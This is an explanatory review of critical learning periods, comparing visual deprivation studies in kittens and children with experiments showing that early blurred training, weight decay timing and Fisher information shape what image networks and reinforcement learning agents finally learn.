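# Critical periods in artificial neural networks, from image classifiers to reinforcement learning agents

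## What a critical period is and how to look for one in a neural network

A critical period is a limited window, usually early in development, in which a temporary disturbance causes a loss that later normal experience does not repair. The idea comes from biology, where researchers have applied it to how ducklings attach to a parent, how birds learn songs and, above all, how sight develops. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, applied it to artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. They reported that an image-recognition network trained for too long on blurred pictures at the start never performed as well as one trained only on sharp pictures, however long they trained it on sharp ones afterwards. Later papers make similar claims about reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial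 and error.

Does a bad start do lasting harm to a trained network, and is the answer the same for an agent that gathers its own experience? There is some reason to expect no lasting harm in either case. Biologists attribute the timing of critical periods in animals largely to biochemical changes that first permit and then restrict rewiring in the brain. Artificial networks do not undergo such changes. Unless the experimenter intervenes, the training procedure can still alter any connection at the end of training, so enough good data might be expected to undo the effect of earlier bad data.

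### The deprivation experiments

Children born with a cataract, a clouding of the lens, often saw poorly for life even after surgeons had removed the clouded lens and corrected the focus. In his Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, Wiesel (1981) counts this observation among the influences on the experiments that he and David Hubel started in the early 1960s. They stitched shut one eye of each young kitten. The closed lid let light through but no shapes, much as a cataract does, and the open eye served as a control within the same animal.

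Kittens that spent their first three months with one eye shut were blind in that eye after it was reopened. Hubel and Wiesel then recorded from single cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. In a normal cat, 84% of these cells respond to either eye, according to Mitchell and Maurer (2022) in *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited*. After early deprivation, over 98% did not respond to the eye that had been shut, according to Voss (2013) in *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*.

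Three months of closure in an adult cat had no such effect, which suggested that age was the decisive factor (though the first comparison rested on one adult animal). Closing both eyes of a kitten did less damage to the cortical cells than closing one, which disuse alone could not explain. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the two eyes compete for the same cortical cells, and that an eye without patterned input loses cells to the other eye.

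They called this window of vulnerability the "critical period", and in 1970 they reported its timing in cats. Vulnerability begins near the start of the fourth week of life, stays at its peak until some time between the sixth and eighth weeks, and ends around the close of the third month. Voss notes that three or four days of eye closure within this period were enough to cause lasting effects. The end date was uncertain because it depended on a single cat, which the researchers examined only after it had spent a long time with both eyes open, when some recovery could already have taken place. Later studies found effects from deprivation that began at eight or nine months, though Mitchell and Maurer stress that even these findings rest on a handful of animals.

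An experiment of this kind has to separate the age at which deprivation happens from the time it lasts. A kitten deprived from birth to ten weeks differs from one deprived from birth to four weeks on both counts. Olson and Freeman (1980) dealt with this by holding the length constant. They closed one eye for 10 to 12 days in each of 14 kittens, began at different ages, and recorded from the cortex. Mitchell and Maurer replot their results with a simple index:

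deprivation effect = (p − N) / (100 − N)

Here p is the percentage of recorded cells that the open eye dominates, and N is the same percentage in normal animals. A score of 0 means deprivation had no effect, and a score of 1 means the open eye dominates every cell. If N were 40, for instance, a kitten with p at 85 would score 0.75. Plotting the index against the age at which deprivation began gives a sensitivity profile. In cats, sensitivity peaks at about four weeks and then declines over months. Researchers working on neural networks set out to reproduce this curve, more than the original finding of blindness in kittens.

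In humans the corresponding condition is amblyopia, a reduction in vision that remains after doctors have corrected the fault in the eye itself. *Sensitive Periods in Visual Development* (Maurer and Lewis, 2013) describes tests on 28 infants treated for dense cataracts, each tested within ten minutes of first seeing a focused image. They were treated at ages from one week to nine months, but their acuity was on average about that of a newborn and had not improved with age while they waited for patterned input. It then rose quickly, and some children treated for a cataract in one eye reached normal levels by their first birthday if they had worn a patch over the good eye for much of the time. From about the age of two, however, they fell behind other children again. A study that stopped at twelve months would have reported that these children had fully recovered. Mitchell and Maurer call this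 a "sleeper effect", in which damage from the first months becomes apparent only when the next stage of development fails to occur. Adults who develop cataracts, by contrast, can live with them for years and see normally after surgery.

### Critical and sensitive periods

*Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior* (Knudsen, 2004) defines a sensitive period as any limited stretch of development in which experience affects the brain unusually strongly, and a critical period as a sensitive period in which the change is irreversible. Knudsen's example of a critical period is the one for the balance between the eyes in the visual cortex. Barn owls have a sensitive period, but not a critical one, for building a midbrain map that links sounds to places. If an experimenter distorts a young owl's hearing or vision, the map comes out badly wrong, but the owl can still acquire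 a normal map as an adult once its senses are back to normal and its surroundings are rich enough.

Researchers disagree about what separates a critical period from a sensitive one. Maurer and Lewis explain that many authors prefer "sensitive period" because vulnerability tapers off instead of ending abruptly, a distinction based on the shape of the decline and not on permanence. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, doubt that the window in the visual cortex has a distinct opening, and argue that its only defining feature is its closure, with the permanence that follows. Permanence is the more useful criterion for work on machines. A curve showing that early disturbances hurt more than late ones establishes a sensitive period, but testing whether the harm lasts requires a long stretch of normal training after the disturbance.

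Even in animals, it is hard to determine whether the effects of deprivation are permanent, because the answer can depend on whether researchers test behaviour or record from cells. Wiesel describes a monkey whose eye was shut from day 21 to day 30 of life and which then lived for four years with both eyes open. At first it seemed blind in the deprived eye, but it slowly regained an acuity of between 20/80 and 20/100 in that eye, against 20/40 in the other. Most of the cortical cells still did not respond to the deprived eye, though the monkey also developed a squint, which may have limited the cells' recovery. Similarly, Voss writes that no cell will ever respond to an eye kept shut past three months, while Mitchell and Maurer cite cats deprived until four months of age that regained substantial acuity.

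Whether a loss can be reversed also depends on the kind of later experience. Hubel and Wiesel found that if they opened the deprived eye of a three-week-old monkey and closed the other one, the cortex switched completely to responding to the newly opened eye. The same reversal at one year had no effect. So a loss that persists under ordinary conditions may still be reversible by a drastic intervention. Such a loss still counts as the product of a critical period by the definition at the start of this section, because the comparison is with normal experience.

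Different visual skills have different critical periods. In children, deprivation can damage acuity if it begins at any time in roughly the first ten years, but it harms the perception of large-scale motion only if it begins within about the first year. A result about one skill and one kind of deprivation may therefore not apply to others.

### How an image network learns

A neural network's weights are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly units in one layer influence units in the next. An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a probability for each possible label, such as "cat" or "lorry". Most networks in the blur experiments are convolutional, which means they pass small filters across the whole picture so that the same weights detect an edge or a texture wherever it appears. Early layers respond to fine local detail, and later layers combine it into larger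 patterns.

Training normally starts from random weights. The network labels a small batch of pictures, a loss function scores how far the answers are from the correct labels, and a procedure known as gradient descent shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

In this formula, w stands for the weights, ∇L(w) for the slope of the loss L with respect to them, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Researchers often lower η during training, following a rule called the learning-rate schedule. An epoch is one complete pass through the training pictures, and a training run may last a hundred epochs or more. Researchers usually measure success by test accuracy, the share of pictures not used in training that the network classifies correctly. Test error is the share it gets wrong.

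Plasticity here means a network's ability to learn from new data. It is distinct from accuracy, because a network can perform well on its current task with little capacity left to adapt to another, or perform badly and still adapt quickly.

### How an agent learns from reward

A reinforcement learning agent has no list of correct answers. It acts in an environment, which may be a video game, a simulated robot or a maze. At each step it observes the current state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that says how good the immediate result was. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and training aims at a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less, so the quantity to maximise is

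G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Many agents also learn a value estimate, a prediction of G from a given state or for a given action. Training commonly compares the prediction for one state with the reward that follows plus γ times the prediction for the next state. Because the learning target includes one of the agent's own estimates, an early error can contribute to later ones. These agents often also have a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which training repeatedly draws batches, so old experience can keep affecting the weights long after the agent's behaviour has changed.

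Reinforcement learning also involves exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best to find out what they lead to. Without it, an agent may settle on the first tolerable strategy it finds and never reach the parts of the environment where a better one would yield more reward. An agent's policy also largely determines its training data, whereas an image classifier's dataset is fixed in advance. A poor start can therefore affect both the agent's weights and the experience that might have corrected them. Chance also plays a larger part than in image classification, so experimenters repeat a run with several seeds, each giving different starting weights and other random choices.

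### Three experimental designs

The experiments on neural networks follow three designs. In *deficit removal*, the experimenter degrades the training input for a time, restores it, continues training and measures how far the final accuracy falls below that of an undisturbed network. Achille and colleagues shrank pictures of 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail roughly as a cataract does. After the blur ended, they trained for 160 more epochs on clean pictures, as many as the undisturbed network received. They ran the experiment in two forms, each with a counterpart in kittens. One starts the blur at the beginning of training and varies the epoch at which it ends. The other follows Olson and Freeman in keeping the length of the blur fixed, here at 40 epochs, and varying when it starts. The rise in final test error, as a function of when the deficit starts,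 is the network's deficit sensitivity.

Starting a network's training on blurred images does not necessarily harm it. Human infants also start with blurred vision, and *The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Cusack, 2020) cites work in which networks performed and generalised better after starting with blurred images.

In *guidance timing*, a reinforcement learning method, the experimenter adds help to an agent's training, such as demonstrations or extra reward for progress towards the goal, and varies when that help begins. In *early overtraining*, the experimenter trains an agent unusually hard on its first experience, then continues training normally and measures how much the agent still learns from later experience.

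## The view that early training fixes what an image network can learn

Achille and colleagues conclude from their blur experiments that the first part of training largely determines how good an image network will become, and that the long final phase changes little. They also suggest that critical periods can arise in any learning system, biological or artificial, because of basic constraints on how they learn and process information. Their behavioural experiments mainly address the first claim.

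### Blurred pictures

In their main experiment, Achille and colleagues trained All-CNN, a network built from convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used batches of 128 pictures and a learning rate that started at 0.05 and shrank by 3% each epoch. They blurred every picture for the first t₀ epochs and then trained on sharp ones, for 160 epochs in their 2019 ICLR paper and 300 in their 2017 preprint. The network trained without blur received as many sharp epochs, so a shortage of sharp pictures cannot explain why a long blur led to a worse result.

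In the preprint, the undisturbed network misclassified about 6.4% of the test pictures. A short blur at the start of training did little lasting damage, but when the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error rose steeply. After 140 blurred epochs, it exceeded 18%. (The preprint gives this as a 300% increase, but 18% is nearly three times 6.4%, an increase of about 180%.) This window coincides with the phase in which an undisturbed network improves fastest, before its test error levels off.

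A 40-epoch period of blurred pictures did the most damage when it started near epoch 30, in the middle of the rapid phase. Blur that started much later had little or no effect. A network that saw blurred pictures for its first 40 epochs ended up better than one that saw sharp pictures for 30 epochs and then blurred ones for 40.

The filters in the first layer partly show what the blurred networks lacked. In a network trained only on sharp pictures, many of these filters respond to fine detail. A network trained on blurred pictures learned only smooth filters, which respond to broad patches of light and colour. If the blur ended too late, the network did not learn fine-detail filters even from the sharp pictures that followed.

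### Flipped pictures, swapped labels and noise

Some early changes to the data do little lasting harm, although any early change should do similar harm if a network simply keeps whatever it learns first. Achille and colleagues tested several other deficits, including turning every picture upside down for the first t₀ epochs. Even after more than 100 epochs, the network recovered quickly once the pictures were the right way up, and its final accuracy hardly suffered. Permuting the labels, so that all the cats might be labelled as lorries, had no lasting effect either.

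The researchers attribute the difference to the level at which each deficit acts. An upside-down photograph still contains edges and textures, so most of what the early layers learn from it remains useful. Swapped labels require a change only in the last layer. Blur removes the fine structure that the early and middle layers depend on, and it left the largest lasting loss.

They also replaced the pictures with random noise, as a stand-in for complete visual deprivation. They used noise rather than blank images because a network can settle on a trivial answer to a constant input and then fail to train on anything else. The network had to memorise which label went with which noise pattern. Noise contains no information about real photographs, but it did less lasting harm than blur. The preprint describes the resulting critical period as longer and less pronounced. The researchers interpret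 this to mean that the network learns something false from blurred pictures, namely that images have no fine structure, whereas it learns nothing about images from noise.

These contrasts show that networks do not retain everything they learn early to the same degree. They are weaker evidence that the network has lost the ability to change. A network trained on flipped pictures may already be close to a good solution for upright ones and need only small adjustments, while a network trained on blurred pictures has to build new filters. The two networks could differ in how much they need to change even if they are equally able to change.

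### Other networks and training methods

A second group of experiments tested whether the effect depended on the particular network or training method. ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, has shortcuts that let the training signal reach the early layers more easily. If a weak signal in those layers caused the critical period, the shortcuts should have made the period less pronounced. Achille and colleagues found a sharper critical period in ResNet-18 than in All-CNN. They also measured the gradients, the slopes that determine each weight update, and found that blur, if anything, increased the size of those reaching the first layers.

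The researchers also found a critical period in a fully connected network, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. The effect therefore does not require photographs or convolution. The network had five hidden layers and a fixed learning rate of 0.005. It used no weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, so the effect does not require that either. The effect still appeared with Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

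The same blur did more damage as the researchers made a network deeper by adding convolutional blocks, and they state in the preprint that shallow networks show no critical period. They held the learning rate at 0.001 in these runs so that changes in it would not affect the comparison.

All-CNN still had a critical period when they trained it at a fixed learning rate of 0.001, though over a longer stretch of epochs. They took this as evidence against the explanation that a falling learning rate traps the network in a poor solution. The control shows that the effect can occur without a falling learning rate. But 0.001 is only a fiftieth of the main experiment's starting rate, so the control leaves open whether a high rate after the blur would repair the damage. Pawlak (2025) repeated the ResNet-18 experiment in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*. Accuracy was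 about one percentage point lower overall but fell in the same way, and returning the learning rate to its starting value after the blur recovered much of the lost accuracy.

*Epoch-wise critical periods and singular learning theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports another replication. With batches of 128 pictures, the curve of final accuracy bent between epochs 80 and 100, somewhat later than Achille and colleagues' threshold. With batches of 64, it bent between epochs 120 and 160. Batches of 256 gave a less clear result. Halving the batch size also doubles the number of weight updates in an epoch, so the shift is even larger when counted in updates. The end of the window therefore depends on how the experimenter trains the network, so an epoch number from one experiment does not carry over to another.

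### What the sensitivity curve measures

The sensitivity curve that Achille and colleagues plotted is based only on final test errors, but some later researchers describe its early peak as a peak in plasticity. *On the Importance of Critical Period in Multi-stage Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the finding as "neural plasticity peaks at a particular stage of training". Measuring plasticity directly would mean taking the network at successive epochs, giving it new data and recording how well it learned from that data. Sensitivity depends on both how much the deficit changes the network and how much of that change later training undoes. A network that could recover fully from any disturbance would have zero sensitivity throughout training, however plastic it was.

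Low sensitivity to blur late in training may also mean either that the network has become too rigid for the blur to affect it or that the remaining epochs of sharp pictures repair the damage. The size of the updates matters too, because under the main experiment's schedule the learning rate at epoch 100 is about an eighth of what it is at epoch 30. The experiment in which the blur starts at epoch 0 gives more direct evidence of lost plasticity, because the network then fails to learn what it could have learned from 160 epochs of sharp pictures.

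The size of the loss also depends on the test. Achille and colleagues tested their networks on sharp pictures. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) started training with blurred pictures and also tested on corrupted ones. As the blurred phase grew from 5% to 40% of training, the error on corrupted pictures fell from 19% to 17.3%, while the error on clean pictures rose to 9.02%. The researchers chose 20% as a reasonable balance. A schedule that dropped the blur abruptly and never showed blurred pictures again gave a markedly high error on clean pictures. Early blur can therefore leave a network worse at one task and better at another, so whether it causes a deficit depends on the task being tested.

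### Regularisation early and late

Blur is a harmful disturbance, but timing might also matter for things that help. Two of the original researchers took up this possibility with a new colleague. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, studied regularisation, the name for techniques that help a network do well on new data and not just on its training data. They tested two kinds. Data augmentation shows the network randomly cropped and mirrored versions of the training pictures. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, so that training minimises

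L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual view is that such a penalty works by changing which solution is best at the end of training. If so, it should matter most that the penalty is present at the end.

Golatkar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and All-CNN for 200 epochs and varied when regularisation was active. When they switched it off after about 100 epochs, the networks did as well as those that kept it throughout. For All-CNN, stopping at epoch 75 improved the result. Starting late was much worse. ResNet-18's test error was about 5% with weight decay from the beginning and about 7% with weight decay from epoch 50, even though both networks were minimising the same loss by the end.

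Another experiment applied weight decay for only 50 epochs. Averaged over five runs, a window starting at epoch 0 raised accuracy by 1.92 percentage points compared with no weight decay, one starting at epoch 25 by 1.39 points and one starting at epoch 50 by 0.24 points. A 50-epoch window of data augmentation, by contrast, helped about equally whenever it was applied. In networks without batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer, augmentation mattered most in the middle of training. The evidence for a sharp early window therefore applies to weight decay, not to regularisation in general.

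The researchers argue that the networks could still change after the early phase. After weight decay was stopped at epoch 75 or 100, the size of the weights changed considerably, but test accuracy did not. They infer that early regularisation steers a network towards a region with many similarly good solutions, and that it matters little which one the network reaches. They treat the absence of regularisation as a kind of deficit, comparable to blur.

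In the reviews of *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* that NeurIPS published (2019), one reviewer doubted part of this. The reviewer pointed out that the weights were still shrinking at the end of the runs with late weight decay, so those networks might have caught up with more training. The reviewer also suggested that networks may already be close to their best solution by epoch 100, which would explain why stopping regularisation then does no harm. Another reviewer welcomed the experiments that the researchers added in response, which covered two more datasets and a different kind of augmentation.

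The learning rate makes the first objection more serious. Weight decay is applied through the training updates, so its pull on the weights weakens as the rate falls. The main schedule cut the rate by 3% an epoch, which means more than three quarters of the total pull possible over 200 epochs comes in the first 50. Golatkar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they held the rate constant for 60 epochs at a time, but they cut it tenfold at epoch 60, so weight decay was again far stronger early on. They call their test with a fixed rate of 0.001 inconclusive because the error was almost twice as high as under the other schedules. That high error also casts some doubt on the fixed-rate control in the blur experiments, which used the same rate, although Achille and colleagues had judged it high enough for training to converge.

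The researchers considered one explanation based on step size. Batch normalisation makes a network's output insensitive to the scale of its weights, so shrinking the weights mainly makes each update larger relative to them. Networks with weight decay only in epochs 50 to 100 had larger relative updates for most of training than networks with it only in epochs 0 to 50, but performed worse. The researchers conclude that larger relative updates help only if they come early.

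### Finding the end of the early phase

If some training techniques stop helping after a certain epoch, dropping them at that point would save computing time. *One Period to Rule Them All* (Fukase, Gama and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find that epoch during a single training run. The technique studied was to show the network three randomly altered copies of each picture per epoch instead of one. This raised the accuracy of ResNet32, a 32-layer network, by about one percentage point but roughly tripled the training time.

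To check their method, the researchers first found the best epoch to switch by brute force. They trained 200 versions of ResNet32 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs each, switching from three copies to one at a different epoch in each version. They judged epoch 24 to be the best point to switch. Somewhat better networks appeared only with switches from about epoch 60, and the researchers did not consider the gain worth the extra time. Their "end of the critical period" is therefore partly a judgement about how much extra training time a better network justifies.

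Their method tracks how far the weights have turned away from their random starting values. At each epoch i they compute the cosine distance

dᵢ = 1 − (θ₀ · θᵢ) / (‖θ₀‖ ‖θᵢ‖)

where θ₀ is the list of all starting weights and θᵢ the list of current ones. The distance is 0 if the weights still point in the original direction, and it grows as they turn away. The researchers rescale both the distance and the epoch number by their maximum values, fit a straight line through five epochs at a time and convert its slope into an angle. When the angle drops below 45°, they declare the critical period over and reduce the augmentation. On this scale, an angle of 45° means that the weights are turning at about their average speed for the whole run, so the rule looks for the moment when an initially fast change becomes slower than average. Applying it during training requires some estimate of how far the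 weights will eventually turn.

The rule picked out epoch 24 for ResNet32, the same epoch as the brute-force search. That is encouraging, but it is one network on one dataset, and the 45° threshold came from the researchers' own initial experiments. They then applied the rule to ResNet50, a larger network, on five datasets:

| Dataset | Training time saved | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
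|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.35% | −0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.47% | −2.36 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 65.79% | +1.02 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 60.31% | −0.20 |
| ImageNet30 | 61.70% | +0.34 |

In their abstract, Fukase and colleagues report a saving of up to 59.67% without loss of performance. The loss in accuracy is small for most of these datasets, but the 2.36-point drop on CIFAR-100 is more than twice what ResNet32 gained from the extra copies.

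They also tried discarding data after the early phase. On CIFAR-10, training on a random half of the images, resampled during training, lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Using all the images until the end of the critical period and a random half in each later epoch lowered it by 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, the drops were 2.9 and 1.4 points. The second approach also uses more data, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

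A strict test for a critical period would withhold something early and then check whether normal training makes up for it. None of these experiments does this. They show that a technique can become unnecessary after a certain point, but it could still be useful later to a network that had missed it. One of Fukase and colleagues' results shows a large benefit from late data. After the early phase, they cut the training data to 1% of the pictures per epoch. Some networks trained on this reduced data to the end, while others returned to the full augmented dataset for the last epoch. That epoch raised accuracy by up to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 11 points on CIFAR-100, even though the learning rate had fallen to a hundredth of its starting value.

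## Explanations from information in the weights and competition between inputs

After long training on blurred images, Achille and colleagues' networks never learned filters for fine detail, even though training could still change every weight. One explanation is that the pattern of how strongly a network's output depends on each weight forms early, and later training may be unable to rearrange it. Another explanation is competition, in which whatever a network learns first reduces its errors. Because training works by correcting errors, there may be little left to make the network learn anything else.

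### Fisher information

For an input picture x, a classifier with weights w assigns a probability p(y) to each label y. One way to find out how much a weight matters is to change it slightly and see how far these probabilities shift. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between the old probabilities p and the new ones p′:

KL(p, p′) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p′(y)]

The sum runs over all labels. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

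Fisher information determines this divergence when the change in the weights is very small. Let g be the list of slopes of log p(y) with respect to each weight. The Fisher information matrix is

F = E[g gᵀ]

where E stands for an average over pictures from the dataset and over labels drawn from the network's own output probabilities. The matrix has one row and one column for each weight.

To link F to the divergence, suppose that a small change δ turns the weights w into w + δ. The divergence is the average of log p − log p′, and expanding it in powers of δ gives a linear term and a quadratic term. The linear term is −δ · E[g]. It vanishes because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are:

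E[g] = Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The quadratic term is −½ δᵀ E[H] δ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p(y). Differentiating log p(y) twice gives H = ∇²p(y)/p(y) − g gᵀ. The first part of H averages to zero, again because the probabilities sum to 1, which leaves −E[H] = F. The result is

KL(p, p′) ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ

a relation that Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, uses to connect changes in the weights with changes in the output. Achille and colleagues omit the factor of ½, but this does not affect comparisons between epochs or layers.

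The wiring of these networks never changes, so Achille and colleagues use Fisher information (F) to measure "effective connectivity", meaning how much the output depends on each connection. If F is small in some direction, moving the weights that way barely changes the output.

A network with a million weights would have a Fisher matrix with a trillion entries. The researchers therefore compute only its trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal:

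tr(F) = E[‖g‖²]

The trace is estimated by taking a picture, drawing a label at random according to the network's output probabilities, and summing the squared slopes of that label's log-probability with respect to every weight. The result is averaged over many draws. The drawn label need not be the correct one, whereas ordinary training gradients are computed from the correct label. The size of those training gradients showed no clear trend during training and did not track sensitivity to blur.

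This estimate is noisy when the loss changes irregularly from one set of weights to the next, so the researchers used it mainly for ResNets, whose loss is relatively smooth. For All-CNN, they found how much random noise they could add to each weight before the loss rose appreciably, since a weight has high Fisher information if even a little noise raises the loss.

### The rise and fall of the trace

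A network can keep learning while the information in its weights falls. In a ResNet trained on sharp pictures, the trace rose steeply at first, then fell once test accuracy began to level off, even though accuracy kept improving slowly. Achille and colleagues interpret the rise as memorisation and the fall as a kind of forgetting, in which the network sheds redundant connections and discards details that do not help it classify pictures.

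The trace was high in the same epochs in which blur did the most lasting damage. To compare the two curves, the researchers fitted the formula

F(t) = a exp(c Sₖ(t)) + b

where F(t) is here the trace at epoch t, and Sₖ(t) is the deficit sensitivity for a blur of k epochs that starts at epoch t. They used blurs of 40 and 60 epochs, and the curves matched closely. The match is striking because the trace comes from a network that never saw a blurred picture, while each point on the sensitivity curve comes from the final test of a network that did.

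But the formula has three adjustable constants, so the fit mainly shows that the curves have similar shapes. Many quantities change quickly early in training and slowly later, and any of them might fit similarly well. The correlation therefore does not establish that a high trace makes a network vulnerable, or that a falling trace ends the critical period.

The fall in the trace can also have a simpler cause than the loss of connections. Consider a model with a single weight w that gives label 1 the probability

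p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx))

and label 0 the probability 1 − p. The slope of the log-probability with respect to w is (1 − p)x for label 1 and −px for label 0. Averaging the squares of these slopes gives

F = p(1 − p)²x² + (1 − p)p²x² = p(1 − p)x²

At input x = 1, a weight of 0 gives p = 0.5 and F = 0.25, while a weight of 2 gives p ≈ 0.88 and F ≈ 0.105. Fisher information falls by more than half only because the model has become more confident, not because it has lost a connection or forgotten anything.

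This model has not become less able to learn either. If the correct label switches from 1 to 0, a step of gradient descent lowers w by ηp, where η is the learning rate. The step is 0.5η when w = 0 and about 0.88η when w = 2, so the weight initially moves faster where Fisher information is lower. A weight that starts at 2 has further to move, but it still learns the new label, so the model has no critical period.

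The same factor, p(1 − p), also matters in real networks. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, explain that it shrinks late in training, when a network already classifies most examples correctly and can reduce its loss further by scaling up its last layer. The smaller factor lowers the curvature of the loss, which Fisher information approximates. Growing confidence could therefore account for part of the fall in Fisher information that Achille and colleagues observed, though their results do not show how much.

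### Where the information sits

The researchers also calculated each layer's share of the total Fisher information in All-CNN. The objection about confidence applies less to these shares, because a more confident output lowers the Fisher information of every layer and much of the effect cancels out in the ratio.

In a network trained only on sharp pictures, the middle layers (the third to the fifth) held most of the information. Blur removes the fine structure that these layers depend on, and training with it shifted the information to the sixth and seventh layers. If the blur ended early, the sixth layer quickly lost information and the middle layers gained it. If the blur lasted until epoch 100, each layer's share barely changed afterwards, and the middle layers remained underdeveloped. The researchers call this ability to redistribute information *information plasticity*, and they identify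 its loss with the end of the critical period.

Other deficits fit the same pattern. Upside-down pictures, which do no lasting harm, left the distribution of information across layers unchanged. Random noise shifted information towards the lower layers instead of the upper ones. The researchers suggest that this shift may make it easier for the network to reorganise later.

These measurements locate the damage more precisely than test accuracy can, but they do not explain why the information stays where it is. The network may be unable to redistribute it, or it may already classify its training images well enough that gradient descent changes the middle layers little. Information plasticity, as Achille and colleagues use the term, covers both possibilities.

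### Bottlenecks and traps

Because Fisher information approximates curvature, Achille and colleagues also interpret learning geometrically. The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each position is a set of weights and the height is the loss. Where curvature is high, the ground rises steeply on either side, as in a narrow pass. In this interpretation, a network goes through one or more of these bottlenecks while it learns useful features, then enters a wide valley where curvature is low. If the images change from blurred to sharp before the crossing, the network can still reach a good valley, but if they change afterwards, it stays in the valley it has already entered.

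A simpler explanation would be that blur pushes every network towards the same bad solution. The researchers reject it because each network would then either reach that solution and perform badly or avoid it and perform well, so final accuracy would drop abruptly at some duration of blur. In their experiments it declined smoothly. This argument counts against a single bad solution with a sharp boundary, but it does not rule out many bad solutions of varying quality. Average accuracy over several runs could also decline smoothly if longer blur led a larger share of the runs to the same bad solution.

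In a dialogue on LessWrong, kave and Baker discuss an explanation based on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how well different regions of weight space explain the data. Baker treats training as a random search whose "temperature", or degree of randomness, falls over time. While the temperature is high, the search moves easily between solutions that use fine detail and solutions that ignore it. Once the temperature is low, a network that has seen only blurred pictures can no longer switch to a solution that uses fine detail.

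Smaller batches make the updates more random, so the theory predicts that they extend the critical period. Baker bet ten dollars on the opposite, which seemed intuitive because smaller batches also produce more updates per epoch. Smaller batches did delay the bend in the accuracy curve, as the theory had predicted. The successful advance prediction counts in the theory's favor, but other theories in which noise helps a network escape poor solutions predict the same result.

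Baker also estimated the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more combinations of nearby weights fit the data about equally well. The estimate rose as longer periods of blurring lowered the final accuracy, and levelled off when the accuracy did. This is weak evidence, because Baker had no reliable curve for normal training to compare it with, and reports that a mathematical error, found after replicating the original experiment, had reversed the predicted direction of change. A first run with batches of 64 showed no clear transition, but Baker discarded it because changes to the code had altered the training settings. Like the single trap, having only two kinds of solution does not easily explain the smooth decline in accuracy.

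### Changing the trace directly

Experiments on regularisation complicate the link between Fisher information and performance. Golatkar and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks that had received weight decay for different lengths of time. Networks whose Fisher information trace peaked higher during training tended to have better final test accuracy (r = 0.92), but the trace's final value did not correlate strongly with accuracy (r = 0.29, not statistically significant). In the blur experiments, by contrast, higher Fisher information went with worse accuracy. Golatkar and colleagues suggest that both too much and too little curvature may be harmful.

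Part of the link between weight decay and the trace may reflect the scale of the weights. With batch normalisation, halving all the weights that feed into a normalised layer doubles the output's gradients with respect to those weights, which quadruples their contribution to the trace. Weight decay shrinks weights, so it can raise the trace without changing what the network computes.

Changing the trace and measuring the effect is a better test of cause. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) did this in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* by adding a penalty to the loss function to keep the trace low. They first trained networks with learning rates 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one, which raised the trace early in training and lowered test accuracy by as much as nine percentage points. Adding the penalty recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. For example, a small convolutional network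 on CIFAR-10 reached 71.3% with the low rate, 79.7% with the low rate and the penalty, and 76.9% with the best rate and no penalty.

Final accuracy was significantly worse when Jastrzębski and colleagues introduced the penalty later in training, although a short delay at the start seemed to help. They also trained one network with strong regularisation and another with weak regularisation for 20 epochs, then continued training eight copies of each with weak regularisation. The copies of the network with the lower trace ended in flatter regions of the loss.

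This is the best evidence that the early trace, or something closely tied to it, affects how well a network finally performs. It does not confirm the explanation of critical periods, because these networks never saw degraded images. Confirming it would require changing a network's Fisher information during or after the blurred phase of training and checking whether the network recovered better.

### Competition between two inputs

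Hubel and Wiesel attributed the effects of closing one eye to competition with the other eye. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, looked for similar competition in networks with two inputs. They split each CIFAR-10 picture into left and right halves and fed each half through its own copy of the early layers of ResNet-18. The network then added the two results and processed the sum in shared layers. They blurred the right half for the first t₀ epochs, then trained the network on sharp halves for another 180 epochs.

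They measured how much each unit near the output depended on each half, using a score they call relative source variance:

R = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

Here V_A is the variance of the unit's response when input A changes and input B stays fixed, and V_B is the variance when B changes and A stays fixed. A score of 1 means the unit responds only to A, −1 means it responds only to B, and 0 means it responds equally to both.

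After normal training, most scores were near 0. After a long blur, the units responded only to the half that had always been sharp, even though both halves had by then been sharp for 180 epochs. Test accuracy also fell, but much less, because one half of a picture is often enough to identify what it shows. Accuracy fell more in deeper networks.

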